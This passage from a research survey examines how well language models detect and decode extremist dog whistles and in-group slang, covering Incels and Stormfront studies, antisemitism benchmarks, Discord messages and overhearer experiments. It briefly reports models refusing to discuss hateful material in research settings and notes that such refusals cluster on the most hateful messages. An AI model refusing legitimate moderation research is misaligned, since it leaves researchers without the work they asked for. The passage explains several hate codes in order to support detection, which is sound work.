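Llama 3.3 70B was the best classifier on both forums, with an F1 score of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. The full instructions raised scores by about ten points over the barest prompt. Adding example posts didn't reliably improve scores further. The examples led most models to give more positive classifications, which raised recall and lowered precision. De Kock and colleagues suspect that this happened because the prompt said where the posts came from. If so, the models were partly judging words by where they appeared, and a monitor assigned to a suspicious forum would be prone to the same mistake.

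Incels users build many of their words from a few common parts. Someone who exercises to improve his looks is a "gymcel", and improving one's looks is "looksmaxxing". Of the 1,401 accepted words, 570 contained one of seven such parts, and a model can detect these words without interpreting them. When de Kock and colleagues excluded these words, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%, much closer to Stormfront's 64.4%.

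Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the test. Accepted words made up 46% of the Incels candidates but only 13% of the Stormfront ones, and a high F1 score is easier to get when accepted words are more common. A program that accepted every candidate would score 63% on the full Incels list and 23% on Stormfront. Against those baselines, the 64.4% on Stormfront looks more impressive than the Incels result.

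Scores for retrieval were broadly similar, although searching a whole post sounds harder. This is less surprising because, for each post, de Kock and colleagues checked one target word and ignored everything else on the model's list. A model could flag five innocent words in the same post without lowering its score, even though a moderator would have to read all five.

#### Explaining them

The decoding test covered only Llama 3.3 70B. The model wrote 2,400 definitions, 300 for each combination of forum and level of help, and the experts graded them. For Incels words, 44.7% of its definitions were correct with the prompt that gave the least help, and 90.3% were correct with ten posts. For Stormfront words, 73.5% were correct with ten posts.

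The jump from 44.7% to 90.3% isn't entirely due to the posts. The prompt with ten posts also named the forum, while the barest prompt described the word as coming from "an online conversation" and didn't mention extremism. But the posts clearly helped a lot. For Incels, the first post helped only a little and the full ten helped substantially, while for Stormfront the first post brought a large improvement and the other nine added hardly anything.

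This is strong evidence that a model can work out many meanings from usage. It's weaker evidence about monitoring, because an expert had already picked out every word on the list, and the prompt stated this. Monitoring also requires someone to notice when a word like "rope" is being used as code in a given post.

De Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to translate an Incels post about a film in which "normies" (ordinary people) were "roping" and others were "going ER". "Roping" means suicide. "Going ER" means committing a mass murder that targets women, and refers to Elliot Rodger, a mass murderer whom the forum idolises. Llama translated "roping" as forming romantic relationships and "going ER" as experiencing extreme distress or rage. Both guesses make a readable sentence, so a moderator who saw only the translation would have had no reason to doubt it.

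### Why the explanations fail

A model can't recover some meanings from usage, however many posts it is given. Stormfront users sign off with "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", but Llama expanded it to "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". Posts containing the acronym show that it's a friendly farewell among Ku Klux Klan sympathisers, but not which words the letters stand for. De Kock and colleagues think extra posts stopped helping on Stormfront because its users favour acronyms and symbols, whereas Incels slang is more about showing membership than hiding meaning.

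But the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, explains "KLASP" in a public database of hate symbols. A monitor that could search the database would get this code right. So for Stormfront, a good reference library might help a monitor more than another hundred posts would.

Example posts can also mislead. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic joke about identifying as an attack helicopter, but all ten posts given to Llama were about actual helicopters, so it reasonably defined the word in that sense. When given only one post, it sometimes fitted its definition so closely to that post that it did worse than with none. More posts would make these errors rarer, but they would still happen with the best dog whistles, because the coded use of those terms is a small fraction of their total use.

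Other errors came from the form of the word. Llama sometimes read the ending "-cel" as if it came from "excel", which turns an insult into a compliment. It also had trouble with words that have an everyday meaning, such as "fob", which can mean a key holder but is also a derogatory term for immigrants.

In a few cases the model gave no definition because it refused to discuss hateful material. This happened mostly with the barest prompt, which gave no research purpose. Kruk and colleagues had more trouble. Google's Gemini service blocked some answers even after they turned off its adjustable safety filters, and the texts that triggered the blocks included words like "terrorists" and "groomers". Mixtral sometimes replied that it couldn't help.

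Refusals seem to be one of the easier problems to fix. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, found that Gemma 3 12B failed to give a usable yes or no about 15% of the time, either refusing or answering with a label like "ambiguous". A prompt that led the models through the analysis step by step cut refusals to almost nothing. Without such a fix, a monitor that treats "no answer" as "nothing found" will be most likely to miss the most hateful messages, because refusals cluster there.

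### Does cleaner training data make a worse monitor?

de Kock and colleagues blame part of the problem on how companies prepare training data. Developers commonly remove toxic text before training, so that the model won't produce such text itself. Doing so can even improve the model's performance on ordinary material. But a model that has hardly seen extremist writing will have a poor grasp of extremist vocabulary, and it will be badly suited to monitoring it. Since one model can't easily serve both purposes, they argue for separate ones: a clean model for writing, and a specialised model that has read the forums and does the monitoring.

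To test how much training on forum posts helps, the researchers took XLM-T, a small model that classifies text rather than writing it, and trained it to fill in hidden words in about nine million posts from each forum. They then trained it to rate other online posts, mostly jihadist and far-right ones, for how radical they were and how urgently they called for a response.

Extra training on forum posts helped in English. After training on Incels posts, the model's F1 score for urgency rose from 64.6% to 68.1%. Its score for radicalisation rose from 56.9% to 62.1% in a version that also learned to predict the writer's ideology. The Incels posts helped even though most of the test material came from quite different movements. Stormfront posts alone slightly lowered the basic urgency score. The French results were mixed, which is not surprising, since the forums are mainly in English. On a separate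 hate speech test, Stormfront posts improved the detection of hatred against immigrants by about one point, and Incels posts did the same for hatred against women.

These gains are modest and don't quite establish the argument about filtering. XLM-T is much older and smaller than the models companies now use as monitors, and its task was to rate posts, not decode words. A direct test would be to train two large models that differ only in whether toxic text was filtered from their training data, then compare how well they read Stormfront. De Kock and colleagues didn't do this, and their decoding results partly count against the argument. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 90.3% of the Incels words when given ten posts, so a longer prompt made up for most of whatever its training lacked.

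The filters also probably remove less than the argument assumes. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) examined Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion tokens of text that a research institute compiled to train its OLMo models. They had several language models search a random sample of 200,000 documents for extremist content and another model check the results. From this they estimate that Dolma probably contains hundreds of thousands of extremist or hateful documents. Most of Dolma comes from web collections that other developers use, so the same pages were probably used to train many other models.

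Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that had passed both automatic checks and classed ten as extremist and six as hate speech without an extremist narrative. The rest included news reports and heated but non-extremist politics. Nine of the ten extremist documents were right-wing, one was left-wing, and none was jihadist. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, models have read a good deal of far-right material and very little from some other movements, and may therefore monitor far-right speech better. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms' strict rules on terrorist content, which are applied mainly to jihadist groups, could explain the imbalance.

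### Newer models and antisemitic content

The most thorough recent work is on antisemitism, which relies heavily on old tropes and code words but also includes plenty of open abuse. These tests therefore measure something broader than whether models understand dog whistles.

Patel and colleagues tested eight open models, released in 2024 and 2025, on 11,315 tweets, 17% of which human annotators had labelled antisemitic. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 score of 66%, when they ran their step-by-step prompt 30 times on each tweet and took the majority answer. Simpler prompts scored about nine points lower. On an earlier, smaller version of the dataset, the method reached 73%, slightly better than a GPT-3.5 model that other researchers had specially trained for the task.

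The prompt had five steps, and removing each in turn showed which ones mattered. The helpful steps asked the model to look for hidden tones such as sarcasm and coded language, to consider whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or drawing attention to it, and to judge the writer's overall attitude to Jews. Surprisingly, most models did slightly better without the step that told them to compare the tweet with the official definition of antisemitism. This fits the case of Cynthia McKinney's speech. The models most needed help working out the speaker's attitude, which a definition doesn't provide.

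The 66% may understate how well the models did with the information they had. The annotators could look at a tweet's images, links and replies, while the models saw only its text. Patel and colleagues read some of the tweets the models had missed and agreed that nobody could have classified them without the missing context. The models also made clearer mistakes, such as treating a typing error as a slur.

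Explaining what to look for seems to help most when the content is coded. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, gave GPT-4o (2024) short reports of antisemitic incidents on American campuses and asked it to sort them by type. When they added a definition of each type, its F1 score for historical tropes and symbols rose from 61.8% to 74.7%. For physical assault, which isn't coded, the score rose only from 86.8% to 87.6%. *Cracking the Code* (2025) reported a similar result for hateful posts in Chinese and English, with models detecting more implicit hate speech after the prompt described six common ways of coding it.

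General descriptions of this kind can't replace the key to a particular term. On some French forums, "Suédois" (Swedes) is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) includes a post describing something as "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes", which GPT-4o mini explained as a comparison of prices. *ToxiFrench* notes that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake. Little in the post would make an outsider suspicious except the slightly odd choice of Swedes.

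Two ADL studies cover the big commercial chatbots, though they graded the chatbots' replies to users, not their ability to monitor messages. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats with six of them between August and October 2025. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic's Claude came first with 80 points out of 100 and xAI's Grok came last. The models were generally better at rebutting familiar tropes, such as Jewish control of the media, than at dealing with extremist material. They did worst when asked to summarise a document, and some summaries repeated the arguments for a hateful theory without indicating that anything was wrong with it. This finding bears most directly on monitoring, because people who can't read every message are likely to ask a model for a summary.

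The ADL's later study found that the leading chatbots were all worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post. A model's score in English may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would monitor a forum in another language.

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in any of these tests: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4, all from 2026. They used 2,000 posts that they had collected from TikTok and Bluesky between October 2025 and May 2026. Two trained annotators marked every coded expression. The models had to say whether each post contained one and pick out the exact words. One version of the prompt included only a few worked examples, and another also included a *taxonomy*, a list of eleven general ways in which people disguise meaning.

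| | F1 for posts, no taxonomy | F1 for posts, with taxonomy | Coded expressions found, no taxonomy | Coded expressions found, with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.1% | 83.9% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.6% | 83.0% | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.0% | 82.2% | 53.4% | 58.9% |

(The F1 scores here are averages of the score for coded posts and the score for uncoded ones.)

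Even with the taxonomy, these models missed at least a third of the coded expressions, though they judged whole posts fairly well. They did better on whole posts partly because a post with three coded expressions counts as a success if the model notices one. GPT-5.4 gained the most from the taxonomy, but the share of correct answers among the expressions it picked out fell from 79.1% to 70.7%.

Firoozfar and colleagues also tried four older taxonomies, each covering fewer kinds of disguise. With some of these, the models did worse than with no taxonomy. One likely explanation is that a model given an incomplete list stops looking for anything that isn't on it. Giving a monitor a glossary of known dog whistles could have the same effect.

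These posts came from mainstream platforms, and the disguised subjects included sex and drugs, so the scores don't transfer directly to a forum like Stormfront. Current models would probably beat Llama 3.3 on the IYKYK words, if only because newer training data contains more explanations of them. A fairer test would follow the one on new Korean words and use terms that the forums coined after the model's training ended, with an unpublished expert list.

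## Why do outsiders misunderstand, and how much context do they need?

People can understand every word of a conversation and still not follow it. The psychologists Michael Schober and Herbert Clark measured this in an experiment published in 1989. A *director* had a set of cards in a certain order. A *matcher*, who had the same cards but couldn't see the director's, had to put them in that order by talking with the director. Overhearers heard the whole conversation and tried to match the cards too, but couldn't speak.

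Each pair repeated the task with the same cards over several rounds. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. The matchers got almost all the cards right. Overhearers who listened from the beginning got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening at the third round got only 68% to 73% right, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

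The overhearers spoke the same language as the pair and heard the same words. But those who arrived late had missed the rounds in which the pair worked out what to call each card, and none of the overhearers could ask questions.

### How two people end up with private names

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had used much the same task to study how pairs agree on names. Their cards showed twelve *tangrams*, geometric shapes that vaguely resemble people. In an example that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark give from that study, a director first said that one figure looked like someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot well above the other. The matcher mentioned a slanted diamond on the right, and the director confirmed it. This exchange took 54 words. In the third round the director called the figure "the person climbing the stairs", and the exchange took 11 words. By the sixth round the director said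 only "Um, stair climber", and the matcher replied "Okay".

*Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) reports that directors used an average of 42 words per figure in the first round and 10 in the sixth. Different pairs also chose different names. In Schober and Clark's experiment, people called the same figure "the rice bag", "the whale", "the complacent one" and "the stretched-out stop sign". An overhearer who arrives late and hears "the whale" has to guess which figure someone thought looked like a whale.

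Psychologists call this sort of temporary agreement a *conceptual pact*, and people keep to it even when a simpler name would do. In one experiment, pairs had to tell three shoes apart and called one, for example, "the dress shoe". Most kept calling it that after the other two shoes were gone, but they tended to drop the extra word with a new partner. One pair of tangram players never agreed on what they were looking at, so the director talked about "your monk and my machine gun".

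People shorten their name for something only when their listener responds. In the 1960s, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had people describe abstract drawings repeatedly. One drawing started as "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and ended as "the martini". When a partner answered with remarks like "uh-huh" and "which one?", the average description fell from ten words to two. When people spoke into a tape recorder for a future partner, their descriptions didn't get shorter.

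Two people can develop an in-group code just by talking to each other a lot, without meaning to hide anything. Messages between colleagues who have worked together for years will probably contain some phrases that a monitor can't interpret, and those phrases may well be innocent.

### Why it matters that an overhearer can't ask

Speakers usually explain only until the person they are talking to understands. Clark and Bangerter illustrate this with a recorded conversation in which Ann wanted to mention a couple called Ford. She said "the Fords?" with a rising tone and paused. Her friend Betty didn't react, so Ann tried "Mrs Holmes Ford?" and then "the cellist?" Betty said "Oh yes", and Ann went on with her story. An eavesdropper who still didn't know who the Fords were would have got no further help, because Ann was checking only whether Betty understood.

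An overhearer can learn something from such exchanges. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, cite evidence that overhearers follow instructions more easily when they hear a dialogue than when they hear a monologue. But they point out that overhearers, like people who read a conversation later, can only guess what the speakers mean. Most language models that process dialogue have also learned from conversations they took no part in.

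A small pilot study tested how well outsiders can tell when a participant needs clarification. Three people read transcripts of a game in which one player tells another how to arrange pictures in a scene. They read up to a certain point and decided whether they would ask a question there. They did this for 90 points, and the original player had asked a question at half of them. The readers' average F1 score for predicting those questions was 0.51, which is worse than the 0.67 they would have got by asking every time. They also disagreed with one another, asking at between 36% and 85% of the points. This suggests that outsiders are bad at spotting from a transcript where the participants were unsure, though 90 decisions by three people can't establish much.

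Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark tested how much overhearing helps once the overhearer is allowed to talk. A director did six rounds with one matcher, then started again with a second. The second matchers had spent the first six rounds in one of four situations, with eight groups of students in each. The table shows how long the first round with the new matcher took and how many words the director used per figure.

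| Second matcher's earlier situation | Time for the round | Director's words per figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the director as part of the group | 70 seconds | 15 |
| Watched and listened from the next room, and could see the figures | 128 seconds | 23 |
| Listened in the same room, but couldn't see the figures | 217 seconds | 46 |
| Did an unrelated task elsewhere | 196 seconds | 30 |

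People who had heard everything without seeing the figures were no faster than people who had heard nothing. Someone reading a chat log is often in a similar position, because they have all the words but can't see what the words refer to. These times depend on how much the director chose to explain as well as how much the new matcher knew, so they don't measure understanding alone. Directors gave longer descriptions to matchers in the next room than to those at their own table, even though both had access to the same information, probably because the directors were less sure that someone outside the conversation had followed it.

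The gap closed quickly once the second matchers could ask questions, an opportunity a monitor never gets. By their sixth round, all four groups took between 38 and 49 seconds.

### Outsiders can still guess a lot

Outsiders can often guess what a private name refers to. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues showed conversations from an online version of the tangram game to people who hadn't played. Given what the players had typed about one figure in one round, these people picked the right figure from the same set of twelve 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Names from the last round were slightly harder to guess than those from the first, but the choice of figure affected accuracy more than the round did.

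Outsiders could guess these names because they weren't arbitrary. "Stair climber" is a poor description of a tangram, but it fits one tangram better than the other eleven. Boyce and colleagues found that the more a description resembled what other groups had said, the more often outsiders guessed correctly. They hadn't planned that analysis in advance, but the result makes sense. An arbitrary private agreement, like the one about "lovely weather", would give outsiders no such help.

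Another experiment by Boyce and colleagues separated the value of having the history from the value of taking part. They picked ten games with especially strong private names and showed every message to 196 new people, about half of whom saw the messages in their original order and the rest in shuffled order. Seeing them in order multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.24, and being one of the original players multiplied the odds by a further 4.35. For example, someone who would get 60% right from shuffled messages would get about 77% right from ordered ones and 94% as a player. The players may have done better simply because they tried harder, as Boyce and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the result fits Schober and Clark's, where overhearers with a complete history did a good deal better but still not as well as the matchers.

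Unlike a monitor, the outsiders could also see all twelve possible answers and learned after each choice whether they were right. The players weren't trying to hide their meaning either, although people who do try in such games often fail.

Boyce and colleagues gave the same task to CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP chose correctly 31% of the time, and 55% after they trained a small network to interpret its scores. It saw each description with no history and did worse than the human outsiders.

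### Vision-language models as overhearers

Wang and colleagues tested seven more capable models, from 2024 and early 2025, on whole conversations. These vision-language models take images as well as text. Researchers had recorded the conversations between ten pairs of students in 2001. Nobody had published the transcripts, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. Each pair did four rounds with photographs of baskets and four with photographs of dogs. For each round, a model got the transcript and a numbered grid of 13 pictures, and had to list the ten that the director described, in the right order.

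The human matchers got every picture right in every round. The three large commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, averaged between 45.8% and 76.5%, depending on the round, the pictures and how much of the earlier conversation they had read. The three open models scored much lower, between 4.4% and 42.8%.

The people who scored 100% could ask questions, so their score isn't quite the right comparison for the models. Wang and colleagues had no human overhearers for these conversations. The nearest comparison is Schober and Clark's overhearers, who scored 80% to 90%, but they were matching different cards and had to keep up with speech, while the models had the full transcript. Even so, the models were probably some way behind human overhearers.

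The models also failed to improve reliably as they read more rounds. When they started at the first round, the three large commercial models gained an average of 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points per round, not much slower than Schober and Clark's overhearers, who gained about ten points between the first round and the fourth. But even the best of these models improved steadily in only 46% of these runs, and most of the gains from later starts were too small or uneven to distinguish from chance. Results also varied a lot between pairs. On first-round conversations about baskets, GPT-4o scored 32 points higher for one pair than for another, and nothing Wang and colleagues measured, such as the number of words or turns, explained the difference.

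Follow-up tests with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best open model, help explain why the models struggled. Telling them the correct answers after each round made no significant difference. They did worse when they got all four rounds at once instead of one after another, with GPT-4o's accuracy in the second to fourth rounds falling by 14 to 26 points. But when Wang and colleagues gave the models only the part of the transcript about a single picture and asked only about that picture, they usually did much better. GPT-4o gained 16 points on dogs, and Qwen gained 13 on dogs and 17 on baskets. So the models could often match a description to a picture, and much of their difficulty was in keeping track of a long conversation.

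These models are old by now, and newer ones may track long conversations much better. Two papers from 2026 address other parts of the problem. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* tests vision-language models as overhearers of people who are working from different maps, and finds that some models overestimate the speakers' common ground. They treat a landmark's presence on the maps as a sign that the speakers have agreed what they are talking about. A monitor that did this could report an agreement between two people who had misunderstood each other. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* proposes that a machine matcher keep three explicit lists: names the pair has settled on, names still under negotiation, and names they have ruled out. A monitor could keep similar lists for each pair of people it follows, but it would have to infer from their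 replies what they had settled on.

### A hundred hard messages from Discord

In the card games, the overhearer always knows the possible answers, but people who moderate real chats don't. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) studied this harder problem in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, using messages from Discord, a chat service organised into separate communities called servers. Their collection dates from October 2023 and contains about 1.28 million messages from 55 servers, which other researchers had found by searching for terms related to cybercrime and other harmful activity.

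One of the team picked out 100 messages that looked hard to interpret because of slang, code words, abbreviations or references to things only insiders would know. In 73 of them, at least one term had a meaning that Wiktionary doesn't list. Three graduate students with training in natural language processing then wrote down what they thought each message meant, under three conditions:

- *Message only*: they saw nothing but the message.
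- *Local context*: they also saw the 20 messages before it and the 20 after it.
- *Full history and outside sources*: they could read the whole channel, search the web, look in online dictionaries and consult a language model.

They completed the conditions in this order and couldn't go back to change an answer. Afterwards they discussed their answers and agreed on one interpretation of each message. An information security expert reviewed these interpretations, which then became the reference for grading all the answers.

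Okatsu and colleagues also tested two open models that OpenAI released in 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran these on their own computers because the messages were too sensitive to send to an AI company. The models got each message alone or with local context, but never the full history or a search tool. Three other graduate students judged whether each answer matched the reference, matched it partly or missed its meaning. The figures for the human readers are averages over the three.

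| Out of 100 messages | Match | Partial match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers, message only | 2.7 | 4.0 | 93.3 |
| Human readers, local context | 5.3 | 13.3 | 81.3 |
| Human readers, full history and outside sources | 62.7 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, message only | 33 | 37 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, local context | 41 | 32 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, message only | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, local context | 58 | 23 | 19 |

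With local context, GPT-OSS-120B matched the reference on 58 messages, while the human readers matched it on about 5. Better use of the conversation can't explain most of this advantage, because the model matched 37 with no context. It had evidently learned a lot of the slang in training. The messages were from 2023, so people had probably explained some of the terms online by the time the models were trained.

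The readers were a weak comparison group because they were neither moderators nor members of these communities, and they worked in Japanese although the messages were in English. Okatsu and colleagues say that future studies should use native speakers of the languages in the chats and experts who know the communities. The readers could also answer "unknown", while the prompt required the models to give an interpretation every time, so the models had more chances to guess correctly. The result shows that an open model from 2025 was far better than an educated outsider at a first reading, but not that it was better than an experienced investigator.

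The 62.7 also doesn't show that people with enough information beat models. The models never had the channel history or the web, and the readers were allowed to use a language model. The same three people wrote the reference, using what they had found with these resources, so when their answers match it, they are partly agreeing with themselves. If all three had misread a message in the same way and the expert hadn't noticed, the misreading would have counted as correct, and a model that understood the message would have been marked wrong.

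The figures do support a narrower claim, that readers understood almost nothing when they had 40 neighbouring messages but most of what they read when they had the full history and outside sources. The design doesn't separate the effects of the history, the web searches and the language model, so we can't tell which helped most.

Okatsu and colleagues chose the messages for their difficulty, so the scores don't measure how well a model would do on a typical day's chat or how common such messages are. The sample is also small. With only a hundred messages, GPT-OSS-120B's score of 58 has a margin of error of about ten points, and the smaller model's gain of eight matches from local context could easily be due to chance. The judges gave the same grade in only 62% of cases, which is why Okatsu and colleagues used a majority vote.

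### Three different kinds of mistake

The models' errors had different causes, and a monitor would need a different remedy for each.

One message read "How much djs left?" The writer meant David Jones, an Australian department store, but the model interpreted "djs" as something related to discounts. Okatsu and colleagues treat this as a matter of local community knowledge. But Australians in general call the store DJs, so it looks more like a gap in the model's knowledge of the world, and a web search that took the writer's country into account would probably have filled it.

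Another message read "Lemme google rw". The writer is clearly going to search for something called "rw", but the readers couldn't work out what it was, even with the whole channel and the web available. It may have been an abbreviation that only a few people used. The readers lacked community knowledge, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily do better, because that knowledge may not be written down anywhere the model could read it.

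The model's most serious error was to explain "isn't that the cheese pizza video?" as a question about a video of pizza. In this channel, "cheese pizza" was a code for child sexual abuse material. The coded meaning is well documented, so the model had probably come across it in training, but it stopped at the ordinary meaning because that made sense. De Kock and colleagues' Llama model made the same type of mistake when it took "roping" to be about romance. A monitor that meets an unknown abbreviation can at least tell that something is missing, but a plausible literal reading gives it no such sign.

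The grading examples also include milder cases of the literal reading. In one message, the writer told friends that it was Friday night and time to wake up and smoke cannabis. One interpretation got the cheerful tone and the weekend right but left out the cannabis, and the judges graded it a mismatch. Another answer correctly described a scheme to push up a price but kept the word "whales" without explaining that it means large investors, and the judges gave it a partial match.

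With enough context, the models had less trouble with unusual spelling than with ordinary words that had a second meaning. The human readers had more difficulty with misspelled and ungrammatical messages. With local context, they could often tell that a conversation was about some illegal deal but not what a particular term in it meant, which is roughly detection without interpretation, in the terms used earlier.

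### Is more context always better?

Okatsu and colleagues used these errors to build a two-part classification. The first part lists what makes a message difficult: abbreviations, unknown words, words with several meanings, mixed languages, non-standard writing, and *entangled dialogue*, where several conversations run through a channel at once. The second lists possible sources of help, including general knowledge, knowledge of a field such as cybercrime, knowledge of the particular community, and evidence in the chat itself, from the spelling of a word to the channel's history months earlier.

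The difficulties are deliberately not paired with remedies, because the same difficulty can need different ones. An abbreviation might be common internet slang, a technical term or a private joke, and a reader often can't tell which until someone has solved it. It's therefore hard to say in general how much context a monitor needs. A single web page would be enough to explain "djs", but the whole channel wasn't enough to explain "rw".

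More context may not always help when dialogue is entangled. In a busy channel, the 20 messages before the one in question may mostly belong to other conversations. A longer excerpt includes more of the relevant conversation but also more of the others, and the model has to tell them apart. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when it got all four rounds of the picture task at once, so extra context can do real harm, at least with a model from 2024.

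How the extra messages are chosen may matter more. The ten posts that helped Llama 3.3 define so many Incels words all contained the word being defined, whereas the 40 messages in the Discord study were simply the nearest ones. A monitor could likewise search a channel's history for earlier uses of a puzzling term before trying to explain it. Okatsu and colleagues recommend this sort of retrieval when models lack the necessary knowledge, but didn't test it. A model would still have to notice that a term needed explaining, and a phrase as ordinary as "cheese pizza" wouldn't prompt it to search.

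### Confidence was a poor guide

When the human readers had the full history and outside sources, they rated their confidence in each interpretation from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 78.5 for answers that matched the reference, 71.7 for partial matches and 75.8 for mismatches. One reader was more confident about wrong answers (79.4) than right ones (75.3), while another was less confident about wrong answers (68.1) than right ones (80.9). The three readers had only 6, 16 and 16 mismatches, so a weak link between confidence and accuracy could have gone unnoticed, though a strong one would probably have shown up.

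Discussion raised the readers' average confidence to 92.1 for the interpretations they agreed on, well above what any of them had reported alone. Some of that increase may be justified because they had pooled what they found, but nobody asked the people who wrote the messages, so there was no way to check. A moderation team that sought second opinions only on its low-confidence interpretations would have let most of these readers' mistakes through.

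## Can a model find coded terms that nobody has listed?

Most of the tests so far gave a model a particular word or message to judge. In discovery, the monitor gets only a large collection of text (a *corpus*) and has to work out which words carry an extra meaning. Many coded words are ordinary-looking words that people nearly always use in their ordinary sense.

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which can be a cocktail or a dog whistle. A detection program can learn to tell these two uses apart. But if people started writing "cosmos" instead, the program would miss the change, because it checks only the words on its list.

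The monitor also has to pick out coded terms from a large vocabulary. One set of Reddit forums used about 45,000 different words in 2018, not counting rare ones. If 400 of them were coded, a test that wrongly accepted 1% of the rest would produce about 446 false candidates, more than the number of real terms.

### Judging a word by its company

Researchers usually begin with a few known terms, called *seeds*, and look for other words that appear in similar contexts. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a *vector*, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, and adjusts the numbers until words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. People on a drug forum might write "gram" and "dealer" near both "coke" and "weed". "Coke" and "weed" would then get similar vectors, so a monitor given one as a seed could find the other.

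Word2Vec gives each word only one vector, so it does badly on common words that only a few people use as code. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, give the example of "ice", a slang name for methamphetamine. Sentences about frozen water outnumber those about the drug, so the vector mostly reflects the ordinary meaning.

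Zhu and colleagues got round this by looking at individual sentences. They also started from plain words that a platform might ban, such as "heroin", so they didn't need any known code words. Their method has three steps:

1. Take every sentence that contains a plain drug name and blank the name out.
2. Ask BERT, a 2018 model that learned by filling in blanks, to guess the missing word. Keep the sentence only if a plain drug name is among the top five guesses. This removes sentences like "Why is it so hard to find ___?", where "jobs" or "him" would fit just as well.
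3. For each word in BERT's vocabulary, add up the probabilities it gets across the remaining sentences, and rank the words by their totals.

Zhu and colleagues ran this method on 1.27 million Reddit posts from forums about drugs and online black markets. Nine of its top twenty candidates were on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's list of drug slang, compared with two of Word2Vec's. Its true precision on drugs was probably higher, because the official list has gaps, such as "mushrooms". When Zhu and colleagues checked ten supposed errors, they judged that only five were real. The method also beat Word2Vec on words for weapons (nine against six) and sex (eight against one).

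Interpreting the terms was harder. When the method ranked 33 drugs as possible meanings of a slang word, its top choice was correct 20% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing.

Drug slang may be an easy case, because a slang name can replace the plain name in most sentences. In a preliminary trial on hate speech, the method produced many false matches for racial slurs. Zhu and colleagues think this is because people use slurs loosely and interchangeably with swearwords. Dog whistles should be harder still, since "88" and "family values" would rarely fit the same blank in a sentence.

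The people on these forums weren't necessarily using coded terms to hide anything. Zhu and colleagues remark that someone who kept writing "marijuana" instead of "pot" on a drug forum might seem like an undercover police officer.

### Looking at who uses a word

If in-group language displays membership, as Halliday thought, then knowing who uses a word should help identify in-group terms. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (de Kock, 2024) presents LISTN-C, a method based on this idea. De Kock tested it on more than four million posts written between April and December 2018 in 50 Reddit forums of the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-women communities.

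The method first measures how much more often a person uses a word than Reddit users in general do:

PMI = log( P(word | person) / P(word) )

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. P(word | person) is how likely that person is to use the word, and P(word) is how common the word is in 40 million Reddit posts from a general collection. If someone writes "normie" eight times as often as average, the ratio of P(word | person) to P(word) is 8. Words that a person uses less often than average get a score of zero.

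This produces a huge table of people and words for each month. LISTN-C compresses the table by giving every person and every word a short vector, so that multiplying a person's vector by a word's vector roughly reproduces their entry in the table. It then sorts people with similar vectors into five clusters. A word's final score is its highest relevance to any cluster in any month.

The clusters matter because the manosphere is divided into subgroups. Pick-up artists write "IOI" for "indicator of interest", and averaging over the whole community would dilute the signal from a word like that. De Kock measured *average precision*, which is high when a method ranks real in-group words above the others. LISTN-C scored 0.77 with five clusters but only 0.63 when it treated the community as one group. Word2Vec scored 0.56, and the best of the simpler statistics scored 0.68. Surprisingly, adding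 information about who talked to whom didn't help.

This test was easier than real discovery. Just over half of its 1,803 words were in-group words, so even a random ordering scored 0.52. The words came from existing lists and the top candidates of two of the methods, so a coded word that all of these missed couldn't lower any method's score. Most of the test words were non-standard words such as "foid", an abusive term for a woman, because those are easier to judge than ordinary words with a second meaning. LISTN-C gives each word a single score, so it can't separate a word's coded uses from its ordinary ones.

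The later study of Incels and Stormfront gives a better idea of how the method works in practice. De Kock and colleagues used a statistical method called LISTN-C to pick candidate words, and this time they kept ordinary words in so that dog whistles could turn up. The experts accepted only 13% of the Stormfront candidates.

### Searching for similar posts

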